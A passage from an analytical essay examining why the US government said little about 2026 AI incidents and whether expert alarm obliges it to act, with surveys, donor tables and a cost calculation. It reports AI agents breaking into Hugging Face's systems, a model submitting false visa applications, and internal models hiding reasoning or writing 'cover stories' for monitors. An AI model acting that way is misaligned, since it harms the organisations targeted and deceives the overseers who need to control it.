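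The post also did not represent the views of the whole executive. Raw Story, citing The Atlantic, reports that the chief of staff and the treasury secretary were open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the federal government to stay out of the industry's way. Yet Lutnick had signed the June letter to Anthropic, so this division doesn't predict very well who would act.

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the Accord's commitments as voluntary. On 4 October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is hard to call either step silence. On 3 December the White House set dates for the companies to carry out parts of the Accord, as Reuters reported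 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The dates somewhat weakened an objection that a sceptic could have raised at first, that the Accord was speech without action because promises are easy to make.

The task force faced its first test within days, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about the false visa applications, one from May and 19 from August. Until then, the department had been silent about them because it didn't know about them. On 9 October the task force issued a statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, demanding that AI companies disclose incidents immediately and warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

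In July, an unnamed official had said that an adviser was monitoring the situation. In October, by contrast, a named body described what a company had told it and set out what it expected, within a day or so of the company's report. The federal guidance on control incidents came out the same month. The executive was therefore not silent about notification in October. But its demand came without a stated penalty, so it counts as speaking without acting until the government enforces it or Congress gives it the means to do so.

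The Force told Anthropic to show "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". This wording is also somewhat awkward, because the administration was keeping its own testing framework from the public. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

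Trump's own remarks that month were milder than the hoax post and acknowledged the danger it had denied. "I don't mind guardrails," the president said, as long as they did not put the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the technology had "bad elements" but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). On their own, though, the remarks were speech without action, and a company reading them would not have learned which guardrails Trump had in mind.

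### Where the charge of silence holds

Sorting the same events by subject makes it easier to see when the charge is fair.

| Subject | Period | Kind of silence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for restricting Anthropic's models | 12 June to mid-July | Acting without explaining | A partial account to Congress |
| Hugging Face break-in | 23 July to at least 6 August | Minimal statement | Trump mentioned "controls" on 29 July, without details |
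| Contents of the testing framework | Early August to at least early November | Acting without explaining | Nothing by early November |
| Predictions of AI catastrophe | 14 September | Denying the danger | Milder remarks in November |
| False visa applications | May to 8 October | Not knowing | Anthropic's notice; public statement on 9 October |

Most of the criticism in the summer was about how little Trump said and did after the break-ins, but the longest deliberate silence was about the government's own testing framework, which it kept private for at least three months. When a president says little about a break-in, the public has only the company's account to rely on. It is worse when a government hides how it decides which models need testing, because no company can explain this without breaking a confidence.

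### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia seems to be the opposite case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare portal breach before OpenAI did, and ministers later tabled emails and messages that showed the government's own delays as well as the company's. Of the cases described so far, this is the fullest account any government gave.

After hearing about the breach, Albanese's office said nothing for four or five days, until the announcement. If a government knows something once any of its agencies does, the silence began when staff at Services Australia read OpenAI's email and lasted nearly two weeks.

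A few days of silence are easy to defend if officials spend them finding out whose data is at risk, but Services Australia was slow to ask OpenAI for details. Albanese was genuinely open, but he may have spoken sooner because the staff worried that the company would go public first.

The British government is a less direct comparison. Anthropic says that Britain's AI institute, AISI, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, which gave part of the British state first-hand technical knowledge of one of the models that the US government restricted in June. But none of the victims named in the 2026 incidents above is a British public body, so ministers had no breach of their own to announce or conceal.

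### When the government is the victim

The Australian case and the visa applications suggest that governments say more when an AI system has interfered in their own affairs. In the two American cases, the less harmful incident drew the stronger response. The White House was monitoring the situation after agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took private code. At the State Department, a model filled in a public web form. An official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems, yet the task force responded with demands to the entire industry.

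Other changes between July and October make the two responses hard to compare. The task force was only five days old when it made its statement, and a new body has good reason to make itself known. Incidents had been accumulating for weeks. The company at fault had been OpenAI in July, but in October it was Anthropic, with which the Defense Secretary had already cut ties in a dispute over military uses of its models.

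Two further cases count against a simple rule. The June letter, the harshest federal action of the year, came when no model had entered any government system. The October statement does not mention that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get into the US Education Department's website, which was also a federal target.

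## Why a head of government may say little

Donations from the industry could lead a president to say little about an AI incident, but so could at least seven other things, some of them fairly innocent. Critics tend to assume the least flattering reason. More than one could apply, since a president could doubt the danger, hear conflicting advice and have rich friends in the industry all at once.

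All eight explanations predict some quiet, so quiet alone is a poor test of them. But the Trump administration was not always quiet. It took strong action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 and made forceful public demands of the whole industry in October. An explanation is stronger if it also accounts for those episodes.

### No channel, or nobody in charge

The most mundane explanation is organisational. Presidents usually speak about an incident after an official has brought it to them with a suggested response. If no agency is responsible for the subject, each office may assume that another is handling it, or several may fight over it. If this explanation is right, responses should be slow and inconsistent, and should get faster once someone is put in charge.

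There is decent evidence that nobody had it. In May, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) described a turf clash over how to respond to Anthropic's model Mythos. Bessent, the treasury secretary, thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. By 18 June the administration's AI team was still taking shape "on the fly", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led AI policy, was stepping back from daily work, and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the policy, was preparing to leave. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks later.

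Still, a president can comment without an agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, six days before Trump answered a reporter's question, so a channel to the president existed. The White House may have had no one whose job was to write the answer, but it can usually find someone when it badly wants to comment on a news story.

### True warnings among false ones

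Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of how a government can have the right information and still be surprised. American officials had plenty of evidence that pointed to a Japanese attack (signals), but also a great deal that pointed somewhere else or nowhere (noise). The signals look obvious now because everyone knows which ones to pick out.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures were usually made by the leaders who received the analysis, and less often by the people who collected the intelligence or wrote the analysis. Leaders interpret ambiguous evidence based on what they already believe. A more sensitive warning system doesn't fix this, because it produces more false alarms, and people who hear many of them stop listening.

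Warnings about AI are common. Raw Story reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An official who regularly hears such warnings and sees nothing happen may give the next one little attention, even if it concerns an incident on a real server. OpenAI's staff received alerts about its agents on 27 June and 5 July and let the tests continue, even though they had technical records that a White House aide would not have.

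But noise explains how people miss an ambiguous warning, and the break-in was no longer ambiguous after 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had done it. Officials could know what had happened and still be unsure whether it was a freak result of one badly built test or an early sign of something worse. That uncertainty might justify a cautious statement, though it hardly explains why the White House gave so few facts.

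### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The strategies he listed for avoiding blame include keeping an awkward issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to somebody else, and joining the popular side once it is clear.

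A president who announces an AI danger becomes partly responsible for it. If nothing happens, the warning looks hysterical, and if something does happen, people will ask what the president did in the meantime. A president who says nothing leaves the company to take the blame. This reasoning predicts that a president will stay quiet while people blame someone else and act once they start to blame the White House.

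The best systematic evidence comes from Hood, Jennings and Copeland (2016). *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective* defines blame as the perception both that somebody could have avoided the harm and that the officeholder was responsible for it. It tracks 106 responses by Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, Bertie Ahern of Ireland and Jean Chrétien of Canada in scandals they faced as heads of government, using hostile press coverage to measure each day's blame.

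Leaders tended to respond actively when blame was high. To some extent they also followed what the study calls a staged retreat, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. Only personal statements systematically affected the next day's blame. When the press attacked Blair over a donation from the head of Formula 1 motor racing, he at first wanted to ignore the outcry and hope it went away. His communications chief wanted to fight back, and after days of criticism Blair went on television to apologise for how he had handled the matter.

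The statements by Trump and his administration in September and October look a bit like a staged retreat. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, which is problem denial. On 9 October the administration's new task force acknowledged that an Anthropic model had done something it shouldn't, but placed the duty to fix matters on the companies, which admits the problem and denies responsibility. The match is loose, because Trump had already talked about "controls" in July and his September post was about takeover and extinction rather than break-ins.

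The four scandals also concerned the leaders' own conduct. A leader accused of taking money can't easily blame someone else, whereas a leader responding to an AI incident may be able to blame a software company. *Confront or concede?* adds that the pattern may depend on a country's political system, because researchers observed staged retreats in majoritarian systems, where one side usually governs alone, and power-sharing systems create different expectations.

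A bigger problem is that blame avoidance can explain opposite behaviors. Weaver's list includes both keeping quiet and joining the popular side, so the theory fits a president who says nothing as well as one who suddenly says a lot. Testing it would require knowing how much blame the president expected at each point. It is also unclear whether avoiding blame works. *Taking the Fall Beats Shifting Blame*, a summary by the textbook site PoliSciData, reports that voters prefer executives who accept responsibility in a crisis. That doesn't refute the explanation, because politicians can be wrong about what works, as Blair apparently was.

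### Voters who reward the cure

Far more people will thank a president for bringing money and sympathy after a disaster than for quietly making a developer fix a flaw before it causes harm. A leader who responds to these incentives will probably neglect near misses and other dangers without victims, and act energetically only after visible harm.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found this pattern in American elections. They studied 3,141 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and removed anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so a county that always votes Republican, or a national recession, shouldn't distort the result. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the incumbent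 party's previous vote.

Relief spending won votes. Each one-unit increase in ln(relief dollars per person + 1) went with a gain of 0.454 percentage points for the president's party. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person therefore gained about 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or 0.77 points. One extra vote cost an estimated $27,000.

Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, won no detectable votes, though it was much better value than relief. Each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run, assuming 4% interest and protection that wears out by 6% a year. From 1985 to 2004 the government still spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

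The study also found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. This limits how far the study applies to AI. Households did not expect payments after the Hugging Face break-in, so even an energetic response would not have included the kind of relief that won votes.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes this whole picture of voters. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would have put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would have put relief first. The preference for prevention held up when people heard arguments against it, and a second survey in 2023 again found strong support. People may give surveys the answer that makes them look wise. In response to this concern, the study cites ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures.

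Both findings could be true. Voters may want prevention but never hear about it, because the press rarely reports on a levee that holds. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If presidents make the same mistake, they will act as if voters were short-sighted even where voters aren't. Mistrust could have a similar effect. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which politicians have private information about their motives, and fully rational voters keep re-electing incumbents who they know spend too little on prevention.

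*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) gives another reason why a sensible electorate might make a leader nervous. A hurricane shows voters how well a governor prepared, even though they don't blame the governor for the storm itself. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose voters think the incumbent has a two-thirds chance of being competent and a challenger has a one-half chance. In calm weather they learn nothing and re-elect the incumbent. After a hurricane they see whether the incumbent is competent and re-elect only a competent one, so the chance of re-election falls from certainty to two-thirds. If voters instead give the incumbent only a one-third chance of being competent, the hurricane raises the chance of re-election from zero to one-third.

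AI incidents may affect politics the way hurricanes do. If so, a leader who is ahead would rather voters didn't look closely at an incident, while a leader who is behind has little to lose if they do. But Trump can't run for president again, so any such calculation in 2026 had to be about his party's candidates for Congress.

### China and the money at stake

A president who dwells on the dangers of AI invites the awkward question of why the country is racing to build it. If the answer is that China will otherwise build it first, talk of danger seems to help the people who want to slow down. The amount of money invested in AI is another reason to say little. The London policy institute Chatham House puts private American investment in AI at $110 billion and Chinese investment at $98 billion in 2025, and cites industry estimates that the biggest cloud companies would spend $527 billion in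 2026.

Trump's own remarks fit this well. When the reporter asked him about the rogue agent in July, he mentioned controls and American leadership together. After the June restrictions, Sacks made the argument more bluntly in a post that Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes. He recalled that Trump had declared a global AI race and a pro-innovation strategy for winning it, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

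But rivalry with China supports the opposite policy about equally well. According to the senior White House officials quoted by TechCentral.ie, the administration's "AI hawks", including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared that China might get hold of them. So you can't predict from rivalry alone whether a president will restrict a model, but the dangers the president takes seriously will probably be the ones that involve foreigners getting the technology.

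It is also unclear how silence about a break-in helps anyone beat China, since a president could call OpenAI careless without slowing it down. Perhaps the White House worried that sounding alarmed might scare investors. But Chatham House also calls AI a small part of the world economy and a peripheral concern for decision-makers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders everywhere are too afraid of the economic consequences to speak, and some may simply be focused on other issues.

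### Ties to the industry

The explanation that got the most attention in August was that Trump owed the industry too much. Rozen and Alper (2026) set out this case in *Trump’s tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats*, a Reuters report of 6 August. Tech companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc, a political action committee aligned with him.

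The larger gifts it lists are these:

| Donor | Amount | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $250 million in the 2024 election; at least $5 million to MAGA Inc in 2025 | Chief executive of SpaceX |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million to MAGA Inc in 2025 | Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $12 million to MAGA Inc since the second inauguration | The firm invests in OpenAI |
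| Asha Jadeja | At least $5 million to MAGA Inc in 2025 | Google investor |
| Stephen Schwarzman | At least $5 million to MAGA Inc in 2025 | Heads Blackstone, which invests in AI infrastructure |

The $300 million seems to include Musk's election spending, in which case he supplied most of it. The donors don't all want the same thing. Musk's company competes with OpenAI, so a president eager to please him would have had no reason to go easy on OpenAI over the break-in.

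The Trump administration had ties to the tech industry through staff as well as money. Trump had brought in Sacks, Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios from the AI company Scale AI. Sacks and Krishnan had left by August, though Sacks still advised the White House from outside.

Steve Bannon complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff", and made the same complaint about the national security agencies. Senator Wyden claimed that Trump was absent because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Amy Kremer, a right-wing organiser, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

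The White House, OpenAI, Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios and the donors Reuters approached did not reply to it. The nearest thing to an answer had come three months earlier, in May, when Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Wiles was writing about possible screening of models and a feud with Anthropic, so this isn't really a denial of what Bannon and Wyden said later.

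Donations and silence can occur together without one causing the other. Rich people in AI may give to Trump because he already opposed regulation, in which case his views explain both the donations and the silence. To show influence, one would need a case in which the White House planned to act, a donor or former colleague asked it not to, and it changed course.

There is one reported case of roughly that kind. The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* says that in May Sacks reportedly convinced Trump to shelve an order that would have asked companies to let the government review their models voluntarily. It adds that Sacks stood to benefit from the policies he helped to shape. This is better evidence than a list of cheques. But Sacks had argued publicly for light regulation, so he may have given the advice out of conviction. Trump also signed an order for a voluntary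 framework on 2 June, twelve days after the White House had last put it off, so any influence Sacks had delayed the order only briefly.

### A divided administration

When advisers disagree, almost any clear statement favors one side, so the safest statement is a bland one. Disagreement can therefore be expected to produce delays and vague phrases. It can also be expected to produce sudden actions by single departments, because an official who can act alone doesn't have to win the argument first.

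Trump's advisers disagreed. Besides the hawks, there was a middle camp, according to officials cited by TechCentral.ie, that included Wiles and Bessent and wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Sacks wanted to leave the companies alone. By late May, Cai and colleagues reported, the White House had delayed its executive order more than once, and the drafting had exposed tensions among the officials involved.

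Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke out of turn when he suggested publicly that the government might vet new models somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. His remark set off nearly a day of anxiety in the industry, and Wiles had to post on social media to calm it, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, which relays reporting by Politico. An aide who watched that would hesitate to volunteer a view on Hugging Face.

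Most of this comes from unnamed officials, who may have wanted to make their own side look sensible, and the accounts don't agree on where people stood. Bessent is privately alarmed in one, "on the fence" in another and an advocate of a voluntary scheme in a third, though all three could be true. More importantly, division explains the staff's silence better than the president's, because Trump writes his own posts and is not known for waiting until everyone agrees.

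### Disbelief

Trump may have said little because he didn't think there was much to worry about. People rarely warn others of dangers they don't believe in, and this explanation requires no hidden motives. If it is right, we would expect him to have openly dismissed the risks as well as staying quiet, and to have shown little interest in individual incidents.

The obvious evidence is Trump's September posts, in which he grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and took the title "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story. That grouping suggests that by "hoax" he meant something his opponents made up to hurt him, rather than an honest mistake. Trump also mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel", and Vice President JD Vance publicly questioned why AI firms had suddenly come to favor restraint. Their suspicion has some basis.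 Large companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so a company's warning about its own product deserves scrutiny.

But a post is weak evidence of a private belief. A president who was worried but wanted to reassure investors or annoy Amodei might have written the same words. The administration's actions are better evidence. The June order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, which suggests that the administration takes that danger seriously. So Trump may disbelieve only in AI takeover, which wouldn't explain why he said so little about hacking in July.

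### What June and October rule out

Nearly all of these reasons fit the quiet of July and August, but far fewer fit the October demands on the industry or the June letter that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

| Explanation | June action | October change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in charge | Fits how it happened | Fits | Stands, as part of the story |
| Lost warnings | Fits badly | Says little | Weakened for anything after 21 July |
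| Blame avoidance | Fits loosely | Fits | Stands, but hard to test |
| Voters who reward relief | Fits badly | Fits only in a broader form | Weakened |
| China and money | Fits well | Says little | Stands for June |
| Industry ties | Fits for Anthropic, poorly for OpenAI | Mixed | Simple version weakened |
| Division | Fits | Fits if the balance shifted | Stands |
| Disbelief | Fits badly | Fits badly | Weakened, except about extinction |

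The June action is hard to reconcile with the explanation that warnings get lost among false alarms, because the government acted on what Anthropic called verbal evidence of a flaw. Officials who had grown used to false alarms would have ignored it. The action also counts against the voter explanation, because the government acted to prevent harm before anyone had visibly suffered it.

Rivalry with China explains the letter much better. It barred foreign nationals from using the models and cited a power aimed at foreign military intelligence. Someone who knew only that the administration wanted to win a race with China could have guessed roughly what it would do. Commerce acted by private letter, without a review by other departments, which fits an administration that was divided and had nobody in charge. Lutnick's signature still doesn't fit easily with the reported camps.

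The events of June give mixed evidence about the influence of industry ties. Favouritism would explain the harsh treatment of Anthropic, which by April was fighting the administration in court after the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Solender and Curi report, however, that both sides tried to keep that dispute separate from Anthropic's other dealings with the government. But in June the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then planned to release it in stages, according to Axios. OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million the year before. At most, the money may have got OpenAI a request instead of an order.

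Both companies disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which allows a better comparison. Anthropic was in a feud with the Pentagon, while the other company's president was a major donor. If favouritism had shaped the response, the White House should have treated Anthropic more harshly over its intrusions, but there is no sign that it did. Ties to the AI industry as a whole would still explain equal leniency, but a sincere preference for light regulation would lead to much the same response.

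October is harder to interpret, partly because so much happened at once. The White House Accord and the task force both came before 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department about the false visa applications, so the White House can't have acted only because an AI model touched its own systems. The applications can explain the angry statement of 9 October, but not why a body already existed to issue it.

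Congressional elections were due on 3 November, so an electoral explanation fits the timing better. Healy and Malhotra allow for exceptions to their rule, such as voters' support for heavy spending on airport security after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite California, where voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds after Hurricane Katrina, with 64% in favour, including many who would gain little. A run of AI break-ins might have made prevention popular in the same way. Blame avoidance leads to a similar prediction, since by August Democrats and some of Trump's supporters were blaming the president's ties to the tech industry for the limited response.

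A purely electoral motive should have faded after polling day, and it's not clear that it did. On 19 November Trump declared his opposition to any robust regulation, which suggests that it had faded. But on 3 December, a month after the election, the White House set dates for companies to hire outside auditors. Setting dates was easy because the commitments were voluntary, but a White House that had only wanted to get through an election could have abandoned them.

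The lack of anyone in charge explains fairly well why the government responded quickly in October, once Clayton's task force existed. The task force responded to an incident within about a day. But the president created it, and a president who wanted to keep quiet would be unlikely to do that. Something had changed Trump's mind, or changed whose advice he took. Chatham House expects durable AI governance only after a crisis makes inaction worse than action. It was writing about international agreements, but a summer of incidents may have had a similar, smaller effect on the White House.

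The evidence seems to favour a divided White House in which nobody was clearly responsible for the subject. It acted quickly when a danger looked like a leak to foreigners, and otherwise waited until incidents and criticism had accumulated. This is a guess about motives based on public behaviour, and a few documents could overturn it.

### Documents that would settle it

The most useful document would be the briefing that Kratsios received in July, with its date and the list of people who saw it. If it never reached President Trump, the organisational explanation becomes much stronger. If he read it and aides drafted a statement that the White House never issued, the comments on that draft would be more useful than everything written about the episode so far. A note reading "wait for the FBI" would suggest a very different reason for the silence from "OpenAI won't like this", or from two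 departments each striking out the other's sentence.

The best evidence that industry ties mattered would be a decision that changed after someone asked for a change. Visitor logs and phone records would not be enough, since presidents talk to donors all the time. Drafts of the May executive order from before and after Sacks spoke to Trump could show such a change. So could comparing the Commerce Department's June risk assessment with whatever analysis lay behind the request to OpenAI. If officials judged the two companies' models equally risky and still sent an order to one and a request to the other, they should have to explain why.

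White House polling and campaign memos from September would show whether anyone had told the president, before the change of tone, that AI worried voters. Disbelief is the hardest explanation to check because it's about what one person thinks. It would help to have sworn testimony from Wiles, Bessent or Kratsios on whether Trump asked for further briefings after July. Senator Hawley is investigating OpenAI rather than the White House, but if he obtains the company's messages to federal officials, they could at least show what it told the government in July and what it asked for.

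## Whether expert alarm obliges a government to act or speak

A president can have poor reasons for saying little about AI and still be right to say little. Whether the Trump administration owed people more is a separate question from why it kept quiet. Those who think it did usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Well-informed people report a serious danger.
2. Their reports are reliable enough to go on.
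3. The government can reduce the danger.
4. Acting or speaking now costs less than waiting.
5. Therefore the government should act or speak.

The conclusion that a government must act or speak combines two duties with different conditions. A government has a duty to act only if it can order, fund or forbid something that makes the harm less likely, and a duty to speak only if it has an audience that can use the information. If an agent has copied a hospital's passwords, a warning lets the hospital change them that day, even if the government has no power over the developer. If officials can get a flaw repaired in an afternoon, they should do so, and they may have no reason to announce it first.

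Another reason for governments to speak is that voters can't judge how well a government is handling a danger they've never heard of. This reason applies even when nobody can do anything about the danger, but it is less urgent than protecting people, and an honest account a few weeks later would mostly satisfy it.

### What people inside the companies report

Informed people are alarmed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording of their request "notably careful and slightly vague".

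By November the reports were blunter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

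These sources reported both observations and predictions, and a government should treat the two differently. The observations were that the models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An inspector with access could check the observations. The predictions included one researcher's view that models smarter than humans would be able to trick people. Mills notes that the internal models had not yet crossed that threshold.

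"Many employees" could also mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and unnamed sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the companies didn't really contradict the sources. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since most of the activity came from a model OpenAI never meant to release.

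### Researchers who are less worried

Outside the companies, opinion is more mixed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,260 researchers to a question about their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs all ranked higher, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

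The 3% figure does not quite refute the alarm, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which is close to the alarmed employees' concern. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations, where few would have seen an unreleased frontier model.

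Researchers give more worrying answers when asked for a probability. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

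Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. His objection is reasonable, because the average answer goes up if people who find a question silly don't respond. Results depend heavily on who answers. At a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

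Researchers may be shifting towards favouring slower AI development. In 2023, about 35% wanted faster progress and about the same share wanted slower progress, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend, though a shift would not be surprising after the summer's incidents.

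Individual estimates vary widely. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). That post also has a section on the many sceptics. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

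Whether the reports are reliable enough depends on how the government wants to use them. They don't reliably measure the chance of extinction, but they are quite good evidence that agents sometimes escape their limits and that developers sometimes fail to notice, because the incidents of 2026 confirmed both. An official can act on that evidence without having any opinion about the chance of extinction.

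Some officials are worried too. In a survey of national security professionals, many saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's announcement of the survey it ran, the lead author said the survey had closed before the recent loss-of-control incidents, so the answers can't be a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

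### Warnings from people who stand to gain

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could keep today's leaders in the lead, and calling a product frighteningly powerful also advertises it. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

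This explains the executives better than it explains everyone else. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also worked at OpenAI and said that "neither company is acting responsibly", Common Dreams reported. That seems unlikely to have helped either company. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic for trying to build AI that can build itself. Caution has even set back some executives' own companies. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

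None of these people is perfectly disinterested. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and a researcher who resigns in public can become famous. Many of the people giving warnings also know one another and read the same papers, so their warnings are not fully independent.

But a suspicious motive is a reason to check a warning rather than ignore it. When a drug company reports that its own medicine may be harming patients, a sensible regulator asks for the data, whatever it thinks of the company. A government that believes Amodei is exaggerating could ask Anthropic for the test results to find out whether he is.

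### What a government could do

Many experts doubt that governments can keep up with AI. Only 5% of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to do so. The other common objection to government action is rivalry with China. "We can't pause," the Treasury replied in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "because the Chinese won't pause."

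That is an argument against one very large measure, not against inspecting a test environment, demanding logs or telling a foreign agency that someone has taken its credentials. The American government also has the means to act. In June, the Commerce Department got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn with a single letter.

The lack of a known fix is a more serious limit. Mills reports that researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, so a government can't order a company to install one. It can restrict what the company does with the model or stop the training, but both are expensive if the warning turns out to be wrong.

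### False alarms and missed warnings

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how the cost premise can be true or false. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings over several years and five of them are true. Each true warning, if ignored, leads to $40 billion of harm. Halting the model prevents half of that harm, but each halt costs $2 billion whether or not the warning is true.

The government could instead send inspectors first, at $50 million a visit. If they correctly confirmed four of the five true warnings and wrongly confirmed 10 of the 95 false ones, the government would halt only those 14 models.

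| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt on every warning | 5 × $20 billion = $100 billion | 100 × $2 billion = $200 billion | −$100 billion |
| Inspect, then halt if confirmed | 4 × $20 billion = $80 billion | $5 billion + 14 × $2 billion = $33 billion | $47 billion |

An immediate halt is worthwhile only if the chance that the warning is true exceeds the cost of halting divided by the harm prevented, which here is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The chance is 5%, so a government that halted after every warning would do worse than one that ignored them all, and one that inspected after each warning would do better than either.

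Now make the harm ten times worse. Halting on every warning gives a net benefit of $800 billion, and inspecting first gives $767 billion. The one true warning that the inspectors miss now costs more than all the halts they avoid. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about what to do, because one is picturing a leaked database and the other is picturing the end of civilisation. (If the imagined harm is large enough, any rumour justifies any measure. That seems to me-too-clever arithmetic a poor guide to policy, and a government would do better to spend more on inspection than to obey it.)

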